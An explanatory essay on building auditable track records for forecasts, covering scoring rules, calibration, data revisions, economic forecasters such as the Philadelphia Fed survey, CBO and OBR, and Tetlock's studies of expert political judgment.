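# Auditable track records for expert and AI-generated predictions about AI

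## What makes a prediction checkable

A track record is a collection of past forecasts and their outcomes. Executives, researchers and hobbyists publish dates and probabilities for what AI will be able to do, and governments and investors act on some of them. AI systems have started producing forecasts too. A record of these forecasts is auditable when an outsider can see what somebody predicted and when, who decided the outcome and by what rule, and how the score was calculated from that outcome.

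Many public claims about AI are too loose to check. For example, the claim that most companies will soon be using AI was already true on one measure in the autumn of 2026 and far from true on another. Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, infers adoption from firms' payments to AI companies. Its data showed more than half of businesses paying for AI by September, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. The US Census Bureau, which surveys American employers every two weeks, put the figure at 25.0% for the fortnight ending 1 November 2026, according to a table that the consultancy Kent Applied keeps up to date in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The same survey data can also give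 two answers, depending on how firms are counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports, from Census data, that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% if firms are weighted by number of employees.

So "most", "companies", "using" and "soon" all need replacing. A checkable version might read:

> Will the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey show that at least 33% of US employer businesses used AI in any business function in the two weeks ending 31 October 2027? Probability: 45%.

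That is a full forecast, with a date, a threshold, a source and a probability. It still needs resolution criteria, which are written rules, fixed in advance, for what evidence decides the answer. Here the criteria would have to specify the national figure, counted by firms, as the Bureau first publishes it. They would also have to cover what happens if the Bureau skips that fortnight (a government shutdown interrupted the series in 2025) or rewrites the survey question.

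Survey questions can change before a prediction is checked. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses about AI use "in producing goods or services"; it then broadened the question to any business function. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that this change raised the share of businesses using AI from about 10% to about 18%. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that the share among companies with 250 or more employees rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% in February 2026. Anyone who had predicted in September that the large-company figure would double within six months would have been right, but much of the increase would have come from the new wording. The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, following an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI". The national figure barely moved,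 from 24.6% to 24.2%, but if a prediction question about AI was carelessly written, people could now dispute whether a figure for "SI" settles it.

A question is resolved when the evidence decides it. If the criteria fail, the organisers annul the question, which means withdrawing it without a score. Either way, the forecast must be archived as a dated copy, in its original words, that the forecaster cannot quietly edit. The evidence needs archiving too. Willison saved his own copies of the Bureau's questionnaire and data file, so anyone who later disputes the wording can check them.

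An archive allows retrospective scoring, in which a grader compares old forecasts with outcomes. The Census survey offers a small example, because the Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. Around the turn of 2026, when 18% were using it, the answers implied 22% within half a year. The actual figure was 20.6% in mid-June and 21.8% in late July. Judging that forecast requires a baseline, a simple forecast that a forecaster ought to beat. The simplest baseline, "no change", would have given 18%, so the businesses did better. For the 2027 question, "no change" gives 25% and a No. "The trend continues" is a tougher baseline, because the share rose by 7.7 points in the 50 weeks to 1 November 2026, and the same pace for another year would bring it almost exactly to 33%. The threshold is 33% for that reason, since a threshold of 26% would have made the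 question too easy.

### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 45% is never simply right or wrong, so graders need a rule for turning probabilities and outcomes into a score. The most common one comes from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried about forecasters who studied the grading system more closely than the weather, and who hedged or "played the system" instead of reporting what they thought. His remedy was to take the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Say 80% on an event that happens and the score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Say 80% on one that does not and it is 0.8² = 0.64. The Brier score is the average over all questions, lower is better, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25. (Brier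 himself added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles everything. Some researchers still do, so scores from two papers are not always on the same scale.)

Why should this stop anybody from playing the system? Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. The score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster's stated probability does not affect the last term, and the squared term is zero only when p = q. Someone who believes 60% and states 60% expects a score of 0.24. Stating 100% instead worsens the expected score to 0.40.

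Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if any other answer has a worse expected score (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Some plausible rules are not proper. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large forecasting website, considers a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. Under that rule, a forecaster who thinks a fair die has a 17% chance of landing on six averages a score of 0.72 by saying so and 0.80 by saying 5%.

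Metaculus builds its own scores on the main alternative to Brier's, the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. It is also strictly proper. Zero is perfect and everything else is negative. The two rules differ most at the extremes:

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
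| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.9 |

The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster ranks higher. The Brier score penalizes a wrong 99.9% forecast barely more than a wrong 99% forecast. The log score penalizes it 50% more, and its penalty for a wrong 100% forecast is infinite, which is why Metaculus caps stated probabilities at 99.9%. Suppose two people forecast the same 20 questions, 19 of which resolve Yes, and one says 99% every time while the other says 90%. The first wins narrowly on the Brier score (0.049 against 0.050, lower is better) but loses on the log score (−0.24 against −0.22, higher is better). Neither rule is the correct one, but a grader who chooses the rule after seeing the answers can decide who wins.

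### Calibration, and what it leaves out

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that when the stated chance was between 80% and 100%, it rained only half the time. Checking calibration takes more data than people tend to expect. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten forecasts at 80% will see six or fewer of the events happen about one time in eight.

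A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated while knowing almost nothing. *Calibeating* (2022) describes a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half of the days marked 50%, but only the first helps anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Their Brier scores differ, 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second, because the score adds the calibration error to a measure of how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones.

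The same example shows why a raw score needs a baseline beside it. Where it rains one day in ten, a person who says 10% every morning scores 0.09 without distinguishing one day from another. Questions about dramatic events within a short period often have the same problem. Most such events do not happen in time, so a person who habitually answers "probably not" scores well. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, goes further, arguing that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares the scores of AI models on 3,000 betting-market questions with the score available from the base rate alone.

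### How many questions it takes

Suppose ten events each have a true probability of 50%. One forecaster knows this, says 50% each time, and scores 0.25 whatever happens. A rival says 60% each time. The rival's score is 0.1² = 0.01 worse per question on average, but on any one question it is either 0.16 or 0.36, depending on the outcome. The rival gets the better overall score whenever six or more of the ten events happen, which is 38% of the time. MacKay, a mathematician, calculates that the weaker forecaster still beats the perfect one about 16% of the time over 100 questions and about 2% over 400.

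The gaps are even smaller between two forecasters who are both good and both somewhat wrong than between either of them and a perfect forecaster. MacKay's rule of thumb is that if their probabilities typically differ by ten percentage points, luck can reasonably explain a difference of up to 0.02 in their average scores over 100 questions. He won his department's 2010 World Cup prediction tournament, which covered 64 matches, by 0.002, and concludes that he probably got lucky.

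Luck has more influence on who wins a forecasting tournament when there are many contestants. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors ranging from zero to 30 percentage points. The most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate never won. The best forecasters give nearly the same probabilities and get nearly the same score, while the scores of mid-ranked forecasters vary more, and there are enough of them that a few get lucky and score higher than the best. The effect is weaker when even the best contestants' forecasts are far from the true probabilities, which is probably more realistic, and Aldous acknowledges that his model treats people's errors as independent although real forecasters read the same news. Still, winning one tournament is weak evidence of skill.

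Winning a forecasting contest can also be evidence of gambling. A proper score rewards honesty only if the prize rises in step with the score. If only first place wins a prize, a contestant in third with a few questions left has an incentive to make wild forecasts, and the leader has an incentive to play safe. MacKay was leading a contest in 2010 when he replaced his own forecasts for the last matches with more cautious ones.

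*Foresight Arena* (2026), a public benchmark for AI forecasting agents, calculates that it takes between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions to distinguish an agent from the market consensus at realistic differences in skill. Overlapping questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. For example, ten questions on one chip-export rule may all depend on a single decision in Washington. Metaculus gives less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others in a tournament.

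### Choosing what to count

Unlike a shortage of data, selective counting of predictions is often dishonest. Suppose a commentator made 20 yes-or-no predictions and ten came true. If a grader excludes six of the misses as too vague to judge, the hit rate is 10 out of 14, or 71%. Counting two of the remaining misses as "essentially right" raises it to 86%. An unfriendly critic could instead keep all the misses, exclude six of the hits as obvious, and report 29%. Each grader can defend every step, and the only protection is a list that was closed before the outcomes were known, with every item accounted for, including annulled ones.

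Another weakness of hit rates is that they record only which side of a cutoff, such as 50%, a forecast falls on, so forecasts of 51% and 99% earn the same credit. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) sets out this weakness formally.

Forecasters on open sites can also choose which questions to answer, and *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) points out that they can improve their Brier score by picking easier ones. The paper adjusts for difficulty by comparing each forecast with others on the same question, and the live tests of AI systems need the same adjustment. If only the final forecast counted, someone could move from 20% to 95% the night before an announcement and be scored on the 95% alone. Metaculus averages the score over the whole period a question is open, so a late change improves the score only a little.

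### Live records, old statements and backtests

Organisers of a live test write down the rules and fix the list of questions, then collect forecasts before the outcomes exist, when nobody can know the answers. They must then wait for the outcomes before they can score the forecasts.

Most prominent people never enter such a test, so a grader has to score their speeches, essays and interviews, which can go back decades. But speakers rarely wrote resolution criteria. The grader, who already knows how things turned out, has to decide which sentences were predictions and what words like "soon" meant, so two careful graders can disagree without either making a mistake.

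Researchers use backtests mainly to evaluate AI forecasters, which are language models, usually with a search tool, that output probabilities. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue a passage word by word, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its training data should contain nothing from after a date called its training cut-off. In a backtest, researchers give the forecaster questions whose outcomes they already know and have it answer as if the questions were still open. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) does this with 8,041 questions drawn from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. Each question uses only information from before a set date and concerns an event that resolved after it. The researchers kept back 965 of the questions for the final evaluation.

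Backtests are attractive because they can supply in an afternoon the thousands of answers that a live test needs a year or more to gather. On the Census question, a live forecaster waits until November 2027 for a single result. A researcher with a model whose training data end in June 2026 could ask it today for the October 2026 figure and score the reply at once, provided that the search tool does not return a November article reporting the answer, 24.6%.

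## Economic forecasters: the Survey of Professional Forecasters and official forecasts

Economists were archiving and scoring forecasts decades before anyone did the same with predictions about AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* is the oldest quarterly survey of forecasts for the US economy. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research began it in 1968, and the Philadelphia Fed took it over in 1990.

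Every three months the Philadelphia Fed sends a questionnaire to a panel of professional economists. They forecast real GDP (the economy's output, adjusted for inflation), unemployment, consumer prices, interest rates, housing starts, corporate profits and more for the current quarter and the next four. They also estimate probabilities, such as the chance that output will shrink in a coming quarter. The Bank keeps earlier forecasts on file alongside newer ones. In one 2026 survey, 37 forecasters expected growth of 2.6% in the current quarter, up from 1.6% three months earlier, according to the Bank's write-up.

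The Philadelphia Fed's *Individual Forecasts* file holds individual forecasters' answers since the last quarter of 1968 under code numbers. Each published survey lists recent contributors by name, but the Bank never reveals who gave which forecast and allows no exceptions, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* page. An outsider can therefore score the person behind a code over many years without learning who it is.

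Some codes vanish from the early surveys for many quarters and then reappear, which suggests that the original organisers gave the same code to several people. The Philadelphia Fed cannot check this because it has no paper records from those years. It does publish a 46-page errata file listing corrections to the historical data. In 2026 it also reissued its third-quarter report because three tables had given the first quarter's "actual" figures instead of the second quarter's.

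### Which GDP figure counts?

A grader scores a growth forecast against the official growth figure, but that figure changes over time. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which measures US output, publishes a first estimate about a month after the quarter ends, revises it a month later, and often revises it again over the following years.

Stark (2010), in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, scored the panel's forecasts for 1985 to 2007 against five versions of each outcome. He used the root-mean-square error: square each miss, average the squares, and take the square root. The result is in the original units, and like the Brier score it penalizes big misses more heavily than small ones. These are his results for growth in the quarter when the panelists were answering:

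| Version of GDP growth used as the outcome | Panel's error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| First release | 1.40 |
| One quarter later | 1.68 |
| Five quarters later | 1.84 |
| Nine quarters later | 1.87 |
| Latest data when Stark did the calculation | 1.92 |

The same forecasts look 37% worse on the last line than on the first. The choice made almost no difference for inflation (0.83 to 0.86), and the government barely revises unemployment figures.

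Forecasts can reasonably be scored against either the earliest or the latest figure in the table. The latest figure is better for judging how the economy really grew, but it can also reflect changes of method that no forecaster could have foreseen, and early figures are available quickly. The important thing is to choose in advance, as was done for the Census question in the previous section.

Stark could make the comparison because the Philadelphia Fed keeps a real-time data set, made up of dated snapshots of the official series, called vintages. Baseline forecasts should also be built from vintages. A baseline for spring 1995 should use only figures that were public that spring, because today's revised data include information that nobody had at the time. This problem, called temporal leakage, also affects language models tested on macroeconomic history.

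### Beating a simple rule

Stark compares the panel with a baseline by dividing the panel's error by the baseline's. If the panel's typical error is 1.4 points and the baseline's is 2.0, the ratio is 0.7. A ratio of 1 means the panel was no more accurate than the baseline.

His simplest baseline predicts no change from the last quarter. A tougher one is an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own recent values. He refitted it every quarter on the 60 most recent observations, as they stood at the time.

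For growth, the panel's ratio against "no change" was about 0.7 to 0.8, but this is a weak baseline because last quarter's growth is a poor guide to the next quarter's. The panel clearly beat the autoregression only for the current quarter, and the ratio came close to 1 further out. On unemployment, the panel beat both baselines by a wide margin, but much of its advantage came from having already seen the quarter's first monthly figure. The gap shrank considerably when Stark gave the autoregression the same monthly data. For ten-year interest rates a year ahead, "no change" did as well as the panel.

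A grader could therefore make the panel look good by comparing its growth forecasts with "no change", or make it look bad by choosing long-term interest rates. Either choice is easy to detect because the files behind the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* contain the panel's forecasts, the baseline forecasts and all five versions of the outcome. Anyone with a spreadsheet can recompute the errors.

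### Testing for bias

Unlike the error and the ratio, the average error shows whether forecasts lean in one direction. It is the main measure of bias at the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for Congress. *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record* (CBO, 2023) gives an example. In January 2017, CBO forecast average growth of 2.2% for 2017 and 2018. Actual growth averaged 2.6%, so the error was −0.4 percentage points.

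Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed a more demanding check in 1969. Plot the outcomes against the forecasts and fit a straight line:

outcome = a + b × forecast

If the forecasts have no systematic bias, the intercept a should be 0 and the slope b should be 1, apart from chance. Take a forecaster with this four-year record:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast growth | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
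| Actual growth | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% |

The average error is exactly zero, but the fitted line is outcome = 1.5 + 0.4 × forecast, so the forecasts are too extreme. A reader should expect about 3.1% when the forecast is 4%, and about 1.9% when it is 1%. With only four years of data the evidence is weak, since an unbiased forecaster would produce a pattern at least this strong about one time in ten.

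Overlapping forecasts make a track record's sample smaller than it looks. CBO compares forty of its five-year growth forecasts with those of other forecasters, one from each year between 1979 and 2018. Forecasts from consecutive years share four of their five years, so only eight of the forty can cover separate periods.

Opposite biases can also cancel out over a long record. The average error of CBO's two-year growth forecasts since 1980 is close to zero, but CBO and the Federal Reserve both tended to forecast too little growth in the 1980s and 1990s and too much after 2000. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* reports that forecasters' systematic errors change over time, and attributes this to changes in the economy that nobody could foresee. If that is right, last decade's bias is a poor guide to how to correct forecasts now.

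Interest rates are a counterexample, because the errors mostly went one way for decades. CBO's five-year forecasts of the three-month Treasury bill rate were too high by an average of 1.2 percentage points between 1983 and 2018. The Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts, was too high by 1.3.

### The recessions nobody forecast

Economic forecasters do worst around recessions. Prakash Loungani, an economist at the IMF, examined consensus forecasts from the 1990s and found that private forecasters had predicted only two of 60 recessions a year in advance. His later study with Zidong An and João Tovar Jalles covered 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 and found that the consensus had predicted five of 153 recessions by April of the preceding year. IMF forecasts were almost identical to the private ones and missed the same recessions. Economists at BNP Paribas charted the Philadelphia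 Fed's survey and saw large overestimates of growth around recessions, even for the next quarter.

This count of missed recessions is a little unfair. A forecaster who sees a 25% chance of a recession next year should still publish a positive number for growth, because growth is more likely. A pessimist who forecasts a recession every year will never miss one, so false alarms should be counted too. The panel's probability answers are better than its growth figures for judging recession forecasts, because a grader can check their calibration.

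That defence does not cover forecasts made after the recessions had started. In the 1990s sample, forecasters had still not recognised two-thirds of the recessions by April of the year in which they occurred. CBO explains that it is often hard to tell that a recession has begun until well afterwards, and then hard to judge how deep it will be and how fast the economy will recover.

### Names and reputations

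Because the forecasters are anonymous, nobody can use the Philadelphia Fed's archive to find out how well a particular bank's economist forecasts. But anonymity also removes a reason for forecasters to publish something other than their honest view.

David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum described that reason in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999). In their model, employers pay forecasters for accuracy and for the publicity that comes from being right when others are wrong. In a toy version, eight forecasters all believe that growth will be 1%, 2% or 3%, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and those who name the right figure split a prize. If seven of them say 2%, the eighth can expect one-sixteenth of the prize by joining them and a quarter of it by saying 3%. The only stable split is two saying 1%, four saying 2% and two saying 3%. Half of the forecasters then publish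 a figure that they all consider only half as likely as 2%.

The average of the eight forecasts is still 2%, the best single guess. This fits what the three economists found in 20 years of named Blue Chip forecasts. The consensus was more accurate than nearly every individual forecaster, yet many kept forecasting far from it, with the largest gaps at the kinds of firm that gained most from publicity.

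Owen Lamont, in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002), found that economists' forecasts became more extreme and less accurate as they grew older and better established. He attributes this to concern for reputation, though skill might simply decline with age. Anonymity may also do less than the survey's organisers hope, because a panelist who already sells a published forecast has little reason to send the Bank a different number.

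### Official forecasters who grade themselves

Government forecasters cannot be anonymous, and some have to publish their errors. By law, the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which has produced the government's official forecasts since 2010, must assess their accuracy at least once a year. The latest assessment, the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), covers the financial year 2024–25. It compares the OBR with the median of outside forecasters:

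| | Outcome | OBR, one year ahead | Outsiders, one year ahead | OBR, two years ahead | Outsiders, two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2024 | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Inflation, 2024 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| Government borrowing, 2024–25 (share of GDP) | 5.2% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 2.7% |

The outside forecasters were closer than the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in four of the six comparisons, although they made their forecasts a month earlier. Their forecast of inflation two years ahead was almost exactly right, while the OBR's was off by about 1.5 percentage points.

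All the forecasters underestimated borrowing. In cash terms, the OBR's March 2024 forecast was £65 billion too low, nearly all because the government spent more than forecast. The OBR must assume that the government will stick to its stated policy, so it sorts its errors by cause. It attributes about £26 billion of the extra spending to ministers' decisions after the forecast, about £18 billion to the effect of inflation and interest rates on the cost of debt, and about £19 billion to its own fiscal forecasting. A forecaster that grades itself has an incentive to make that last category small, but the OBR publishes the split for each kind of spending, so sceptics can at least dispute the individual figures.

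The choice of which forecast to grade also affects a track record. For the five-year comparison, the OBR replaced its official March 2020 forecast with a July 2020 scenario, on the grounds that it had made the March forecast before anyone understood the scale of the pandemic. The substitution was reasonable, and the OBR disclosed it and put the March figures in a supplement. A substitution like this can make a record look better than it is if nobody discloses it. The July scenario came closer on borrowing than outside forecasts did, largely by luck. Spending was £216 billion higher than the scenario and receipts were £180 billion higher, so the two errors mostly cancelled out.

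Data revisions affect the OBR's record too. In March 2024 it forecast the government's 2024–25 receipts almost perfectly in pounds, but its forecast of receipts as a share of GDP was 2.1 percentage points too high, largely because statisticians later raised their estimates of GDP in earlier years.

CBO has the same difficulty with policy because it must assume that current law will continue, while the White House assumes that Congress will pass the president's budget and private forecasters choose their own assumptions. In early 2009, many private forecasters were already counting on a stimulus package that CBO had to ignore until Congress passed it. CBO's errors are still about the same size as those of the Blue Chip consensus. When CBO compared the two on 16 combinations of variable and time span, each was significantly more accurate in one. CBO was significantly more accurate than the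 White House in four of 20 combinations and never significantly less accurate. CBO (2025) added the Philadelphia Fed's panel to the forecasters it compares itself with.

The newest review, CBO (2026), covers the budget for fiscal year 2025. CBO first adjusts its old projections for laws passed since, then compares them with what happened. Its June 2024 projection of the deficit was $214 billion too high, or 0.7% of GDP, against an average error of 1.1% for past projections made that far ahead. Again, larger errors partly offset each other, since CBO's projections were too low by $334 billion for revenue and $121 billion for spending. Much of the unprojected revenue came from customs duties after the administration raised tariffs. CBO also reports the deficit error without the duties, which is $95 billion.

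The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which does not report to the Fund's management, reviewed the Fund's forecasts in 2014. It judged them about as accurate as private forecasts overall, but too optimistic about growth during recessions and crises. They also tended to be too optimistic about countries receiving exceptionally large IMF loans. Staff have the most awkward incentives in those cases, because a large loan is easier to justify if the borrower is expected to recover soon. The office urged the Fund to learn more systematically from its past errors.

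### Did publishing the errors change anything?

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has sometimes changed its model after checking its forecasts against the data. Its March 2022 forecast, made just after Russia invaded Ukraine, assumed that higher energy prices would feed through to wages and other prices, adding a further 25% to their direct effect on inflation. In 2023 the OBR concluded that the true figure was closer to 50%. It has since changed that assumption and rewritten its equations for wages and some prices. It also found that higher interest rates take longer than it had thought to affect the tax people pay on their savings, and changed that part of the model too.

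The corrections came gradually and did not work immediately. In March 2024, months after the OBR had published the 50% finding, it forecast inflation of 1.6% for 2024–25, and the outcome was 2.4%. It overestimated how far government departments would underspend their budgets in 2023–24, made the same mistake for capital spending in 2024–25, and is now reviewing its approach. The overestimates of interest rates lasted much longer. CBO says forecasters in general have made sizable ones since the early 2000s, while CBO was regularly publishing its own errors.

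CBO also uses its past forecast errors to estimate how uncertain its current forecasts are. In February 2023 it forecast average growth of 1.9% over the next five years. Its past forecasts of that kind had a root-mean-square error of 1.2 percentage points, so it estimated about a two-thirds chance that growth would fall between 0.6% and 3.1%. The range shows readers how much to rely on the 1.9% forecast, provided that future errors resemble past ones.

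Self-evaluation is weakest where the answer depends on what would have happened otherwise. Critics argued that the OBR had underestimated how much the government's October 2024 budget would boost the economy. The OBR replied that growth in 2025 was 1.4%, below its forecast of 2%, whereas underestimating the boost would be expected to leave growth above forecast. But US tariffs, energy prices and a long shutdown at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover may have held growth down, and the OBR accepts that one year's data cannot separate these causes. It plans to look again when it has more years to compare.

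The OBR's revised view of energy prices will be tested sooner, because prices jumped again in early 2026 as conflict in the Middle East escalated. The jump came a few days before the OBR published its March forecast, too late to be included.

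## Political experts: Tetlock's study and the intelligence forecasting tournaments

Economists can check their growth forecasts against official statistics, but political commentators have no equivalent source and have mostly graded themselves. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist then at the University of California, Berkeley, saw the result in the 1980s. Few experts of any political leaning expected Mikhail Gorbachev to liberalise the Soviet Union, yet afterwards liberals and conservatives alike claimed that events had confirmed their own theories. Tetlock had recently gained tenure, and according to the Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted a talk of his, he used that security to start scoring experts over the long term. He published the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

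### Experts against a chimp

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work involved commenting or advising on political and economic trends, including officials, professors, journalists and intelligence analysts. Nearly all had postgraduate training. He asked them forecasting questions from 1984 to 2003 and waited for the outcomes.

Each question came with three possible outcomes that covered every case, and the expert divided ten points among them. Collins gives two examples in *Expert Political judgment*: whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. This format kept experts from answering with vague phrases like "growing instability". Sources differ on the number of forecasts. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) gives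 about 28,000, while the University of Pennsylvania's *Philip Tetlock* page gives more than 82,000. The larger figure probably includes each of the three probabilities in an answer as a separate forecast.

Tetlock compared the experts with several baselines. The crudest was a "dart-throwing chimp", which gives each outcome a one-in-three chance. Simple extrapolation rules predicted that the recent past would continue, and formal statistical models used more of the available data. He also compared the experts with undergraduates and with experts answering questions outside their own field.

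The average expert did only slightly better than chance and slightly worse than the extrapolation rules. The statistical models beat everybody. Specialists beat the undergraduates but struggled to outscore experts from other fields. Newspapers often exaggerated how badly the experts did by reporting that they do no better than chance. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, object that the study never showed this.

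Overconfidence alone can erase a knowledgeable expert's advantage over a chimp. On the Brier score, added up over three outcomes, lower is better, and the chimp always gets 0.67 because it gives each outcome the same probability. An expert who puts 80% on a favourite and 10% on each of the other outcomes gets 0.06 if the favourite occurs and 1.46 if it does not. If the favourite occurs half the time, which is much better than guessing, the expert averages 0.76 and loses to the chimp. With forecasts of 50%, 25% and 25%, the same expert would have averaged 0.625 and won.

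The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the contest was unfair to the experts. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), he pointed to a rule in the book's appendix that questions had to pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Experts were therefore answering only questions they found hard, and got no credit for knowing what their field had firmly settled. In a later post, Econlib (2007), he added that the questions were also too easy for chimps. This seems right, because somebody who knows economics had to choose the growth bands, and a chimp choosing its own numbers might have said 900%. Neither point refutes the charge that experts were overconfident on disputed questions, which Caplan accepts. But "barely better than a chimp" describes how experts did on a particular set of questions and should not be read as a general measure of what they know.

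### Foxes and hedgehogs

The experts' averages hid a difference between two overlapping groups. Tetlock named them after the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between the fox, who knows many things, and the hedgehog, who knows one big thing. Hedgehogs applied one favourite theory everywhere and were quick to call outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many sources and often changed direction in mid-argument. According to Gardner and Tetlock, hedgehogs did clearly worse than random guessing, while foxes did better than random guessing and sometimes beat the extrapolation rules. Ideology, qualifications and access to classified information did not distinguish the good forecasters from the bad.

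This is a modest correlation, since even the foxes predicted less accurately than the statistical models. But it is a reason not to treat fame as a substitute for a track record. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's opening chapter, Tetlock reports that the qualities the media prize in pundits are associated with worse judgment.

Foxes and hedgehogs also reacted differently to being wrong. Tetlock asked some experts to state in advance how likely an outcome would be if their own view of the world was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Probability theory then determines how far they should change their minds. For example, an expert might be 80% sure of her theory and say that an outcome has a 20% chance if she is right and an 80% chance if her rival is. If it happens, her confidence should fall to 50%, because 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.8 are equal. According to Collins,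 foxes made 59% of the required change and hedgehogs 19%. In this example, the typical fox would end up at about 62% and the typical hedgehog at about 74%.

### The excuses, and the gaps that let them in

Instead of changing their minds, many experts explained why the forecast had not really failed. Most of the explanations work only because somebody left something out of the original question:

| Defence | Example | Gap in the wording | Repair |
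|---|---|---|---|
| "I was almost right" | Quebec voted to stay in Canada in 1995 by about one percentage point | The question records whether the event happened and ignores how close it came | Ask for the vote share as well |
| "Only my timing was off" | Iraq's weapons of mass destruction will turn up, so be patient | No deadline | Set a date after which the answer is No |
| "An outside shock spoiled it" | The economy would have grown without the oil crisis | The forecast assumed "other things being equal" without listing the things | List the conditions, or state that none apply |
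| "The evidence is somewhere else" | The weapons went to Syria | Nobody agreed who would decide, or from what evidence | Name the source that settles the question |
| "It was the right mistake" | It was prudent to overestimate Saddam Hussein's arsenal | The claim mixed a probability with advice about what to do | Ask for the probability separately |

The three Iraq examples come from the arguments that Tetlock heard in 2004, when he was finishing the book.

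Even when a question is worded precisely, a forecaster who gave an 80% chance to an event that didn't happen can still blame bad luck, and may be right. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) uses the example of a general who gives a battle a 70% chance of success and loses it. One battle cannot show whether the general misjudged the odds, so a grader has to check calibration over many such judgments.

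Experts who say a missed forecast was almost right are sometimes correct. Tetlock let experts argue for partial credit and rescored their forecasts accordingly, which narrowed the gap between foxes and hedgehogs without closing it. Two decades later, he and his colleagues tested how scores on old forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons would change if history had gone differently. If Iran had built a bomb before 2022, the specialists' lead over other forecasters would have grown. If there had been a nuclear war, the lead would have disappeared. Such adjustments are acceptable when the grader publishes both the original and adjusted scores and applies the same rule to everybody, since experts could otherwise raise their scores by adjusting only their own misses.

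Tetlock and his colleagues also use a "clairvoyance test" for forecasting questions. A question fails if someone who could see the future perfectly would still have to ask what its author meant, for example by "declared nuclear power."

### The IARPA tournaments

American intelligence agencies had their own reasons to want forecasts scored, because they had missed the September 11 attacks and misjudged Iraq's weapons. From 2011 to 2015, their research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ran a forecasting tournament in which five university-based teams and a control group estimated the probabilities of events around the world. The tournament had nearly 500 questions, and the teams submitted new probabilities every day. IARPA chose the questions and determined the answers, so no team could pick easy questions or argue that a wrong forecast had been right.

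Most questions looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. One was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. This question has a place, a deadline and a threshold, although people could still disagree about whether a fatal collision between fishing boats counts as violent. The organisers also looked for questions where a sensible answer lay between 10% and 90%, so that nobody could accumulate good scores on near-certainties. They scored the answers on Brier's original doubled scale.

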